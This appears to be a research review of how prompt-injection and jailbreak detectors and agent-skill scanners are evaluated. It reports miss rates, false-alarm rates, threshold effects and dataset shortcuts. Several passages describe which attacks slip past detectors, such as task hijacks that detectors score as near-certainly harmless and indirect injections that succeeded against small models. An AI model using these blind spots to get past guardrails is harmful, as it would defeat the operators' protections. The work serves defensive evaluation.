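Six of the 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. In those 11, which hold 61% of the samples, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the correct label. Labeling every sample with its dataset's more common label, without using the text, would be right about 90% of the time. Fomin's probe was right 81.8% of the time in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, where it had to classify samples from unfamiliar datasets by their content.

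The datasets were also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The classifier used sparse features, which break the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time.

Single-class datasets make this shortcut easy, but they do not explain the whole gap. Fomin also found a 12.5-point gap across five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless text. In those datasets, a text's source does not determine its label, so the probe must have relied on other patterns that did not transfer.

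It is hard to prove which regularities those were. Fomin identified 14 of the 50 most influential sparse features as shortcuts, because their weights shrank or changed sign when a particular dataset was left out. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap:

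| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the detector to hide the source dataset | +0.4, but unstable between runs |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless samples | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

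Deleting the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of injections in tool responses. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin interprets this to mean that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying an attack, so removing the first damages the second.

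This problem resembles spectrum bias in medicine, because in both cases the mix of cases tested differs from the mix in use. But spectrum bias can arise even when the sick and the well differ only in the disease. A pooled benchmark can also reveal which samples are attacks through differences between its source datasets, as if a laboratory had stored all the cancer patients' blood in red tubes and everyone else's in blue ones. Adding harder cases helps against spectrum bias, but it doesn't stop this leak if the new attacks come from another dataset with its own format and no harmless samples.

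### Near-copies in the training data

A random split can also put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. A detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reached 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

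Counting distinct prompts can miss this repetition. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks all contained the same request and differed mainly in their endings. They built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

Exact duplicates can affect LODO too. Fomin found that 10.5% of samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. If a prompt appears in two datasets, holding one out still leaves a copy in the training data, so removing duplicates would probably widen the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

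Some evaluators already check for these problems. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, adds a leave-one-dataset-out test and a version of cross-validation that keeps near-duplicates in the same fold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures the overlap between training and test data directly. It also notes that its findings do not apply to defences that work without recognising injections, such as systems that keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that plans its actions.

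### Limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin warns that a small gap between cross-validation and LODO scores does not guarantee safety in deployment. The left-out dataset is a fixed set of attacks, so LODO does not test a detector against adaptive attackers. Real traffic may also differ from every dataset in the collection. If the datasets were built in similar ways, leaving one out is too easy a test.

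LODO can also be a harder test than it appears. Mosscap was the only source of password-extraction attacks, so leaving it out removed a whole type of attack from training as well as a familiar format. The 20.1-point fall combines both effects.

LODO trains a new classifier for every dataset, so the result applies to a method of building detectors rather than to the product a buyer would get. To test a finished detector, an evaluator needs data from sources that its developer did not use.

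Fomin works for Zenity, an AI agent security company with a commercial interest in showing that existing guardrails leave agents exposed. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, has also published an attack on Prompt Guard, a Meta detector that Fomin compares with the probe. The probe does better on indirect injections at some settings, but Zenity's interest is a reason for caution about that comparison. The interest is less of a concern for the main result, because that result lowers the score of Fomin's own detector and Fomin has released the code.

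### Results by type of attack

A detection rate also depends on which attacks the testers included. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and used it in every test. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

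| Type of attack (number tested) | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (396) | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Direct injections (263) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Indirect injections with harmful content (60) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Indirect injections that hijack the task (150) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

A hijack changes what the model does, for example by making it translate a text it was supposed to summarise, but contains nothing harmful in itself. The larger Prompt Guard would miss about 8% of attacks in a test set with nine jailbreaks for every hijack, and about 62% in a test set with nine hijacks for every jailbreak.

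The detectors were also confident when they were wrong. On average, they gave the hijacks they missed a 0.2% to 0.7% probability of being attacks. Biswas acknowledges that the thresholds partly explain these low scores, since a missed attack must score below the threshold, which ranged from 0.4% to 2.8%. Even so, most misses scored well below it. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch them.

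Calibration error, a common measure of whether probabilities are trustworthy, did not reveal the problem when calculated over all cases. It is the average difference between the probabilities a detector gives and how often attacks occur. For the larger Prompt Guard on indirect injections with harmful content, the error was 0.062 over all cases and 0.907 over the attacks alone. The first figure is low because the test had 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks. A detector that gave every document a probability of zero would have had an error of 0.072.

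Biswas then ran the indirect injections against two small language models, and just over 40% of the attacks worked. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard missed between 53% and 68% of these successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed at least 97%. A controlled comparison suggested that the detectors respond more to suspicious or harmful wording than to the presence of a planted instruction in a document.

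All the indirect injections in this study came from one benchmark, BIPIA, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But Fomin's results on a wider set of indirect injections support the same conclusion, with ProtectAI v2 catching 8.0% and the larger Prompt Guard catching 37.3%.

Both tools also caught 100% of the password-extraction attacks in Fomin's test, but they may have been reacting to the system prompt rather than the attacks. All of those roughly 10,000 samples included the same system prompt, which told the model never to reveal the password.

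Even results for one type of attack can hide large differences between datasets and models. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, Fomin's Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in one indirect-injection dataset but classified only 63.1% of examples correctly in another, BIPIA. The equivalent probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the injections in the first dataset.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Biswas left out BIPIA insertions that were ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, because a detector may be right to pass them. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of guardrails, labels a harmless request inside a jailbreak template as harmless, so flagging the template counts as a false positive. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), two injection detectors caught only about 21% of a set of supposed attacks, which on inspection contained plain requests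 for harmful content and no injections.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The choice of harmless text affects the false positive rate just as much. Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench partly to measure how often detectors block harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. They collected 872 such prompts from public datasets and wrote another 600. Two annotators blindly labelled 200 of them as harmless or not, and agreed on 199.

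The best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one figure, with 1 as a perfect score. The detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the security-related prompts from public datasets and 48.1% of those written for the benchmark. It gave about a third of all these look-alikes an attack probability of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold modestly would not have stopped it from flagging them.

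Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the prompts from public datasets they fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. The added examples resembled the benchmark prompts much more closely than the public ones. A developer who tested only on the benchmark prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on examples like the public prompts would help.

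The original detector's false-alarm rate varied with the source of the harmless text, even among the public datasets. It flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, but 4.7% of those from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. Prompts phrased as instructions, such as requests to play a role, caused far more false alarms than others.

ProtectAI v2 appears in several of these studies, and its false positive rate varies about elevenfold:

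| Harmless text | Tested by | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts and emails | Fomin | Default | 4.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public datasets | Shire and Kim | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| BIPIA emails and tables without injections | Biswas | 0.028 | 39.7% |
| Security-related prompts written for PIDS-Bench | Shire and Kim | 0.5 | 41.0% |
| Prompts containing words typical of injections | Biswas | 0.028 | 46.0% |

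Biswas's much lower threshold accounts for some of the difference, but Shire and Kim found a fivefold difference using one threshold for both of their groups.

Detectors also wrongly flag longer documents. *The Mirror Design Pattern* tested detectors on 2,386 harmless security documents, including white papers and reports that quote attacks. Its own word-based detector flagged 51.9% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3%.

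These are stress tests, so their rates don't predict how often a detector would flag ordinary traffic. An operator who knows the mix of traffic can combine them with the ordinary rate to estimate the overall rate. If 1% of harmless messages resembled the public security-related prompts, Shire and Kim's detector would flag about 1.5% of all harmless messages. For a security team's assistant, where the share might be 20%, it would flag about 7.3%.

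### The best detector changes with the test set

The detector with the highest benchmark score could therefore be the wrong one to choose. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports how detectors trained on the same 694 prompts scored on four test sets. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. The best score in each row is in bold.

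| Test set | Word frequencies | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Sentence meaning plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.595 | 0.935 | **0.954** | 0.843 |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.496 | **0.753** | 0.748 | 0.726 |
| New injections and harmless look-alikes | **0.808** | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.645 |
| New injections and ordinary harmless prompts | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.643 | **0.730** |

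The word-frequency model did worst on familiar data and best on injections mixed with harmless look-alikes. The study attributes the second result to distinctive wording in those attacks, so it is not evidence that simple models are generally safer. The training set was also small, and larger detectors might rank differently.

The study found similar swings in a finished product, the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. Its macro-F1 was 0.724 on the ordinary injection test and 0.454 on the one with look-alikes. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, it caught 33% of attacks on the first test and 0.3% (one of 339) on the second.

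### What a report needs to state about its data

A report on a detector should name every dataset in the test and say how many attacks and harmless samples came from each. Readers can then see whether the source alone predicts a sample's label. The report should also define what counts as an attack, since the same prompt can be labeled an attack in one benchmark and harmless in another.

The report should state when the evaluators collected the test cases and when the developer last trained the detector, so that readers can judge whether the training data could have included the test cases. A public benchmark released before that training may have been included, even if the evaluators did not add it.

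Evaluators should also directly measure the overlap between training and test data. They can list the sources that appear in both, count exact and near duplicates, and explain how similar two prompts must be to count as near duplicates. If they trained the detector themselves, they should publish the leave-one-dataset-out result beside the ordinary one, with a figure for each dataset, because a 25-point drop on one dataset may not be visible in the average.

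The results should list separate detection rates for jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections, and separate false positive rates for ordinary messages, documents, tool outputs and text about security. If a tool has not been tested on one of these categories, the report should keep the category's row in the table and mark it "not tested".

Buyers of a commercial detector often cannot find out what it was trained on. They can still test it on their own harmless traffic from after the detector's release. This traffic is unlikely to be in the training data, and it has the mix of messages that the detector will process in use.

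## One detector, several scores: thresholds, counting rules and updates

Two published figures for a detector can differ widely even when the same testers ran the same version on the same cases. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) tests a gate that drops suspicious documents before a language model reads them. Without the gate, 27.9% of the attacks succeeded. With the gate's threshold at 0.5, 16.8% succeeded and the false positive rate was 2.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut attack success to 10.2% but raised the false positive rate to 27.4%. No single setting of the gate achieves both 10.2% attack success and a 2.2% false positive rate, so a brochure that quoted those figures together would mislead readers even though each is true.

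### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

An evaluation can hide this trade-off by using a different threshold for each benchmark. *Gate AI*, a vendor's paper, criticises both this practice and the failure to disclose thresholds. It pooled 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples. Among the thresholds that flagged at most 1% of the harmless samples, it picked the one with the highest F1 and applied it to every benchmark. It set the limit at 1% because operators report that users start to ignore alarms above roughly that rate.

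| | Threshold limited to 1% false positives | Threshold with the highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the looser threshold because about 73% of the samples are attacks, so false alarms barely affect the score. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, 8.7% of flagged messages would be attacks at the stricter threshold and 2.3% at the looser one.

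F1 is also a poor guide to where the threshold is. In the vendor's five rounds of cross-validation, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. The vendor describes these thresholds as tightly clustered, but they span almost half of the 0-to-1 scale.

The 1% limit applies to the pooled harmless samples, so the share flagged in an individual benchmark can be higher. The detector flagged 2.7% of NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and 1.4% of the harmless prompts from another benchmark, WildGuard.

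*Gate AI* also compares the detector with competitors after re-setting its threshold to match each competitor's false positive rate. That is a fair aim, since two detectors are hard to compare at different false positive rates, but it changes the scores considerably:

| Benchmark | F1 at the single threshold | F1 at the re-set threshold | False positive rate after re-setting | Competitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
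| BIPIA (125 samples) | 80.2% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 88.0% |
| ILION-Bench (400 samples) | 74.6% | 83.6% | 7.9% | 85.2% |
| ILION-Bench (400 samples) | 74.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% | 80.9% |

On BIPIA, re-setting the threshold moves the detector from 7.8 points behind the competitor to 3.9 points ahead. The vendor acknowledges that it chose the re-set thresholds on the same samples it then scored, which inflates the result. It also shows a re-set score only if it is higher than the original, except in comparisons with one rival, Lakera Guard. The single-threshold scores are therefore safer to quote.

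Medical researchers have measured how much choosing a threshold on the test data inflates a score. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* simulates studies that each use the cutoff that works best on their own participants. These studies overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000. This error could be large on a benchmark of 125 samples.

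The vendor's single threshold may have a milder form of the same problem. One passage of *Gate AI* describes choosing it on predictions for the scored samples, and another describes using separate validation data. The effect is probably small, because only one threshold was chosen, using more than 3,000 harmless samples. The results table gives the value of the looser threshold (0.5) but not the stricter one.

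In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim avoided the problem for the detectors they trained by choosing each threshold on a validation set and keeping it fixed for every test. They left other developers' detectors at their default thresholds. They compared F1 only within each group, because a difference between the groups might be due entirely to the thresholds.

Reported false positive rates for a single product can differ widely, as they do for Lakera Guard. According to *Gate AI*, Lakera advertises a rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, based on an internal benchmark and a model calibrated for each customer. Outside researchers measured 12.4% on NotInject and 17.4% on WildGuard's harmless prompts. All these figures could be correct, because the test data, the calibration and possibly the product version differed.

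To estimate how much near-duplicates inflate its scores, the vendor compares F1 from ordinary cross-validation with F1 from cross-validation that keeps near-duplicates in the same fold. It treats two texts as near-duplicates if they share at least about 80% of their distinct five-character runs. The headline figures come from ordinary cross-validation, and the vendor does not state the difference in the text. The check would also miss paraphrases and translations.

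### Two detectors with the same AUC

AUC doesn't avoid these problems, even though it doesn't require a threshold. Suppose two detectors each score 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

Detector A scores 90 of 100 attacks above every harmless prompt and the other 10 below every harmless prompt. A randomly chosen attack therefore outscores a randomly chosen harmless prompt 90% of the time, for an AUC of 0.90. Detector B gives all 100 attacks the same score, which is higher than the scores of 900 harmless prompts and lower than those of the other 100. Its AUC is also 0.90.

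At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each detector can flag only one of the 1,000 harmless prompts. At that limit, detector A catches 90 attacks and detector B catches none. Detector B has to flag 100 harmless prompts before it catches its first attack. At that rate, a service with a million harmless messages a day would have 100,000 false alarms a day.

Real detectors show similar reversals. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. On Llama-3, the MTK detector had an average AUC of 0.962 across twelve families of attack, and a linear probe had 0.938. At a 5% false positive rate, MTK also caught more attacks than the probe, 74.2% compared with 68.3%. At a 1% false positive rate, however, MTK caught 17.4% and the probe caught 41.6%. No other detector that read internal signals caught more than 41.6% at the 1% rate on any of the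 four language models tested. Another detector, GradSafe, caught 81.2% of one family of attacks on Llama-2 at the 5% rate and none at the 1% rate.

A change that raises a detector's AUC can make it worse at the threshold an operator would use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* gave the detector Sheltron the user's request as extra information. Sheltron's AUC on one agent benchmark rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of injections it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Its documentation does not describe this use, so it may not have had suitable training for it.

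A detector with a high AUC can still miss most of its targets at a low false positive rate, and this problem is not new or specific to prompt injection. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a detector of AI-written text with an AUC of 0.89 caught less than 20% of AI-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. In *PromptShield* (2025), among older injection detectors, the one with the highest AUC did not catch the most attacks at low false positive rates.

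The detection rate at a low false positive rate is more useful, but measuring it requires many harmless samples. If a tester sets a 0.1% threshold using 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on the one or two that score highest. Even a 5% threshold is imprecise when it is based on 200 prompts, as in one of the calibrations by Tehabsim and colleagues. They calculate that chance alone could push the actual false positive rate up to about 9%.

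Randomness inside a detector can affect its scores as much as the threshold does. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, which a random seed determines. On the model Mistral, its detection rate for one family of attacks ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed, with a median of 30.3% over 50 seeds. The seed in the released software gives 100%. That seed also had the highest average AUC of all seeds tested on three of the four language models, and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results for several sets of reference prompts.

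### What counts as a flag

Many tools have more than two outcomes, so someone has to decide which ones count as flags. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much the results depend on that decision by auditing an evaluation of CASCADE, a defence they built. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. CASCADE checks text with fixed rules, compares it with known examples, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Its operator can also have a local language model review some of the referred texts and block those it classifies as malicious.

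They ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious:

| Version | Outcomes counted as flags | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reviewing model | Blocked or referred | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Without the reviewing model | Blocked only | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| With the reviewing model | Blocked or referred | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| With the reviewing model | Blocked only | 42.3% | 4.7% |

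Without the reviewing model, CASCADE blocked 51 texts and referred 3,424 (68.5% of all texts). Few operators could have people read that many. Combining the 94.8% sensitivity with the 1.5% false positive rate would describe a detector that doesn't exist, even though both figures come from the same run.

If referrals count as flags, the reviewing model makes no difference to the error rates. But it reduced the share of texts sent to people from 68.5% to 38.6%, and took about 2.5 seconds for each text it reviewed. A report therefore needs to give the number of cases with each outcome as well as the error rates.

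The individual records also show that the 1.5% did not measure what it appeared to. When CASCADE blocked harmless texts without the reviewing model, all 23 blocks came from a component meant to inspect responses from outside tools. The software had instead given this component the first 100 characters of each input, and it reacted mostly to words such as "password". The main blocking rule stopped 24 malicious texts among the first 48 inputs and nothing after that, because its thresholds changed after a warm-up period. Twelve of those 24 texts appeared again later in the run, and CASCADE referred them instead of blocking them.

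### Copies and wrappers in the test set

The 5,000 texts were not 5,000 independent cases. About two-thirds consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a simulated tool response, and nearly all of the wrapped texts also appeared in the test set without a wrapper. There were exact copies as well. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recalculated the results without them, counting referrals as flags:

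| Texts included | Number | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| One copy of each text | 3,649 | 94.6% | 12.2% |
| One copy of each text without a wrapper | 1,255 | 85.8% | 21.1% |

Removing the copies barely changed the rates, but removing the wrapped texts changed them a lot. Four of the wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and contained attack phrases of their own. The fifth was neutral and appeared only around harmless texts. A rule that looked only for the four malicious wrappers would catch 72.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. CASCADE's separate rule engine, with 93 patterns, caught 61.1%.

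The test set included the same texts with and without wrappers, so the audit could isolate the wrapper's effect. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of harmless texts without a wrapper and 3.2% of the same texts with one. For malicious texts, the wrapper raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%.

Copies affect confidence intervals even where they don't change the rates. After grouping each text with its copies and wrapped versions, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had at most 1,286 independent cases. The 95% interval for the false positive rate widened from 10.2%–13.4% to 9.6%–13.9%.

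An overall average can also hide the effect of overlap between the test set and the detector's reference examples. Almost three-quarters of the distinct texts in CASCADE's reference set were also in the test set. Removing the shared texts left sensitivity almost unchanged, but most of them were texts without wrappers, which are harder to detect. Among malicious texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 92.4% of those in its reference set and 83.2% of the others.

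### False positives per document, output or task

A false positive rate also depends on whether it is calculated per output or per task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 agent tasks and assumed that one flagged output would stop a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would stop 69.1% of the tasks. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more, 31.9%, but would stop only 53.6% of the tasks because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks.

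A similar problem arises when a detector reads a long document in sections, or windows, and flags the whole document if it flags any window. With a false positive rate of p per window and N independent windows, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Neighbouring windows usually overlap or resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a vendor that advertised the 1% rate would still mislead anyone who screens documents.

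### Missing and incomparable rates in six published defences

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also read the papers on six other defences for the Model Context Protocol. Only three gave a usable false positive rate, and each rate depended on a different part of the setup. MCPShield's ranged from 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the language model it ran on. MINDGUARD's was 0.9% at the threshold its developers highlighted and 38.9% at a looser one. The third defence's was 3% to 10% across three models and 21.6% with all its protections switched on, which also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

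Two of the remaining papers gave no false positive rate, and one instead gave figures for its attack-testing software. That paper's abstract also claimed a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, while the average reductions in its table ranged from 37.2% to 51.3%. These figures cannot be used to rank the six defences, because the audit did not run any of them and their developers had tested them on different data.

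### When the underlying model changes

Some guardrails read the internal activations of the language model they protect. Replacing that model can change the guardrail's scores even if the guardrail itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for linear probes. They trained each probe on an older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept both fixed when they switched to a newer model.

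Their damage rule compares the false positive rate on the same harmless prompts before and after the update. If the rate at least doubles, the guardrail "fails closed", meaning it blocks too much. If the rate falls to half or less, it "fails open", meaning it is more permissive than the operator intended. They averaged each ratio over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to measure the result.

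In the first phase, 8 of 9 comparisons failed closed. In the second, 2 of 9 failed closed and 1 failed open. Most updates in the first phase turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Most updates in the second were between models that already followed instructions, which is closer to a routine upgrade. The phases also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference in failure rates. Shire and Kim chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first results, and they tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The 11 failures in 18 comparisons are therefore not an estimate of how often updates break guardrails in general.

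The probe's false positive rate rose most with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.1, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, false positives fell by more than 90% and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

AUC may not reflect such changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts score above the fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1%. Raising every score by one standard deviation of that curve would increase the false positive rate to 9.2% without changing AUC.

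Shire and Kim tried an existing AUC-based check for outdated probes, and it flagged none of the 18 comparisons. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer from the first phase, the AUC check detected 1.9% of the damaged cases. A check that estimated the new false positive rate from stored harmless prompts detected 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones.

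An operator can correct the false positive rate by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. In all nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The new threshold does not restore the old sensitivity, however. For the Mistral-7B v0.1 update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold.

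A detector that has its own weights and reads only text would keep the same scores when the protected model changes, but those scores can still depend on the format of its input. Sheltron, for example, accepts a label for the source of each text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that Sheltron flagged 85.6% of the harmless tool outputs in one benchmark when the label was "other" and 4.4% when it was "tool_result".

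### What to state with the figure

A report should give the threshold's value and explain how the testers chose it, including which data they used, how many harmless cases it contained, and whether it was also the test data. Alongside detection rates, the report should give the false positive rate at the same threshold, measured on traffic like the operator's where possible. It can also include AUC, but not as a substitute for these rates.

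The report should define the unit of counting, such as a message, document or task, and give the number of cases with each outcome, including referral to a person. It should also give the results with copies and variations of other test cases removed, and list what the testers excluded. *Gate AI*, for example, discloses that its headline figures leave out three synthetic datasets.

The description of the tool's version should include any reference data. *Gate AI* discloses that the deployed detector was trained further on internal data, so its scores may differ from the published ones. The report also needs a version number. The first version of the CASCADE paper presented results from the rule engine alone as results for the whole system, and anyone who copied those numbers would still have the wrong ones.

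Finally, the report should list the changes after which its figures no longer apply:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New threshold, or a new rule for counting referrals | Both error rates, from saved scores and outcomes if they are complete |
| New detector weights, rules or reference examples | Both error rates |
| New version of a language model that the detector reads or consults | Both error rates |
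| New input format or source labels | Both error rates |
| Different users or documents | False positive rate |
| New kinds of attack | Sensitivity |

Operators can prepare for these changes by keeping a set of harmless prompts from their own traffic and a separate set of labelled attacks. The harmless prompts are enough to detect a change in the false positive rate, but operators need the attacks to detect a loss of sensitivity.

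## Scanners for agent skills that disagree with one another

An agent skill is a folder of instructions for an AI agent. Its main file, SKILL.md, explains a task in ordinary language, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them, using whatever access it has to files, accounts and the command line. A harmful skill can therefore do damage through plain English as well as code.

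ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. About 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so an automated scan was often the only visible sign that a skill had been examined.

### What each scanner inspects

ClawHub collects results from three scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe what each scanner covers. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the three.

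| Scanner | What it inspects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Instructions that give an agent too much power or hide what it will do |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | The skill's purpose, and whether users would expect its behaviour |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | Known malware, bundled code it does not see, and behaviour at run time |

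VirusTotal also uses a language model, in a feature called Code Insight that is built on Google's Gemini. OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal in February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). Under the partnership, ClawHub would automatically approve skills that Code Insight judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block malicious ones.

Another system, ClawScan, produces ClawHub's own verdict. It gives a language model the results of all three scanners, along with information about the skill and its publisher, and the model classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

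### How little the flags overlap

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them. Of those flagged skills, 29,153 (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all 67,453, had flags from all three.

These figures partly depend on how often each scanner flags skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%, so all three could have flagged at most 6.6% of skills in common. SkillSpector accounted for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. But it is more closely related to static analysis than it appears from the headline figures, because it flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with the 49% expected by chance.

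Xiong and Zhang found a similar pattern in June. Their three scanners were VirusTotal, static analysis and one they describe only as based on a language model. Of the 61,990 listings with a usable verdict from all three, 23,702 (38%) had conflicting verdicts. The language-model scanner flagged somewhat more than a third of listings, well below SkillSpector's share in May, so its results should not be read as SkillSpector's.

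Scanners also disagree on other registries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five. Individual scanners in use on ClawHub and Skills.sh flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills.

Their figures also suggest that a scanner's results can change quickly. In their data, from around March 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that had a result, compared with 7.7% in the May data. The registry grew about fourfold in between, and the scanner or the way researchers counted its results may also have changed.

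### Why disagreement does not identify the faulty scanner

Suppose one scanner flags 1,000 skills that another passes. The amount of disagreement is the same whether all 1,000 are harmful and the second scanner missed them, or all are harmless and the first raised 1,000 false alarms. Agreement doesn't show that the scanners are right either, because they may all miss the same kind of attack. Xiong and Zhang's three scanners all passed 37,842 listings, but their verdicts alone don't show how many of those were harmful.

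Two scanners can also disagree without either being wrong. A skill that openly reads a user's email may contain no malware but still need careful review before anyone installs it. If VirusTotal found no malware in the skill and SkillSpector warned about the email access, both results would be correct.

Researchers need a reference standard to measure errors. The easiest to produce is another automated verdict, which they call a "silver" label, as opposed to a "gold" label that people have checked. Koc and colleagues published ClawScan's verdicts as silver labels. The language model GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them. It classified 61.9% of skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious.

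The table treats those verdicts as correct and gives the share of "bad" skills that each scanner flagged, under two definitions of bad.

| Scanner | Suspicious or malicious (25,710 skills) | Malicious only (206 skills) |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | 74.8% | 6.8% |
| VirusTotal | 13.1% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 12.0% | 12.6% |

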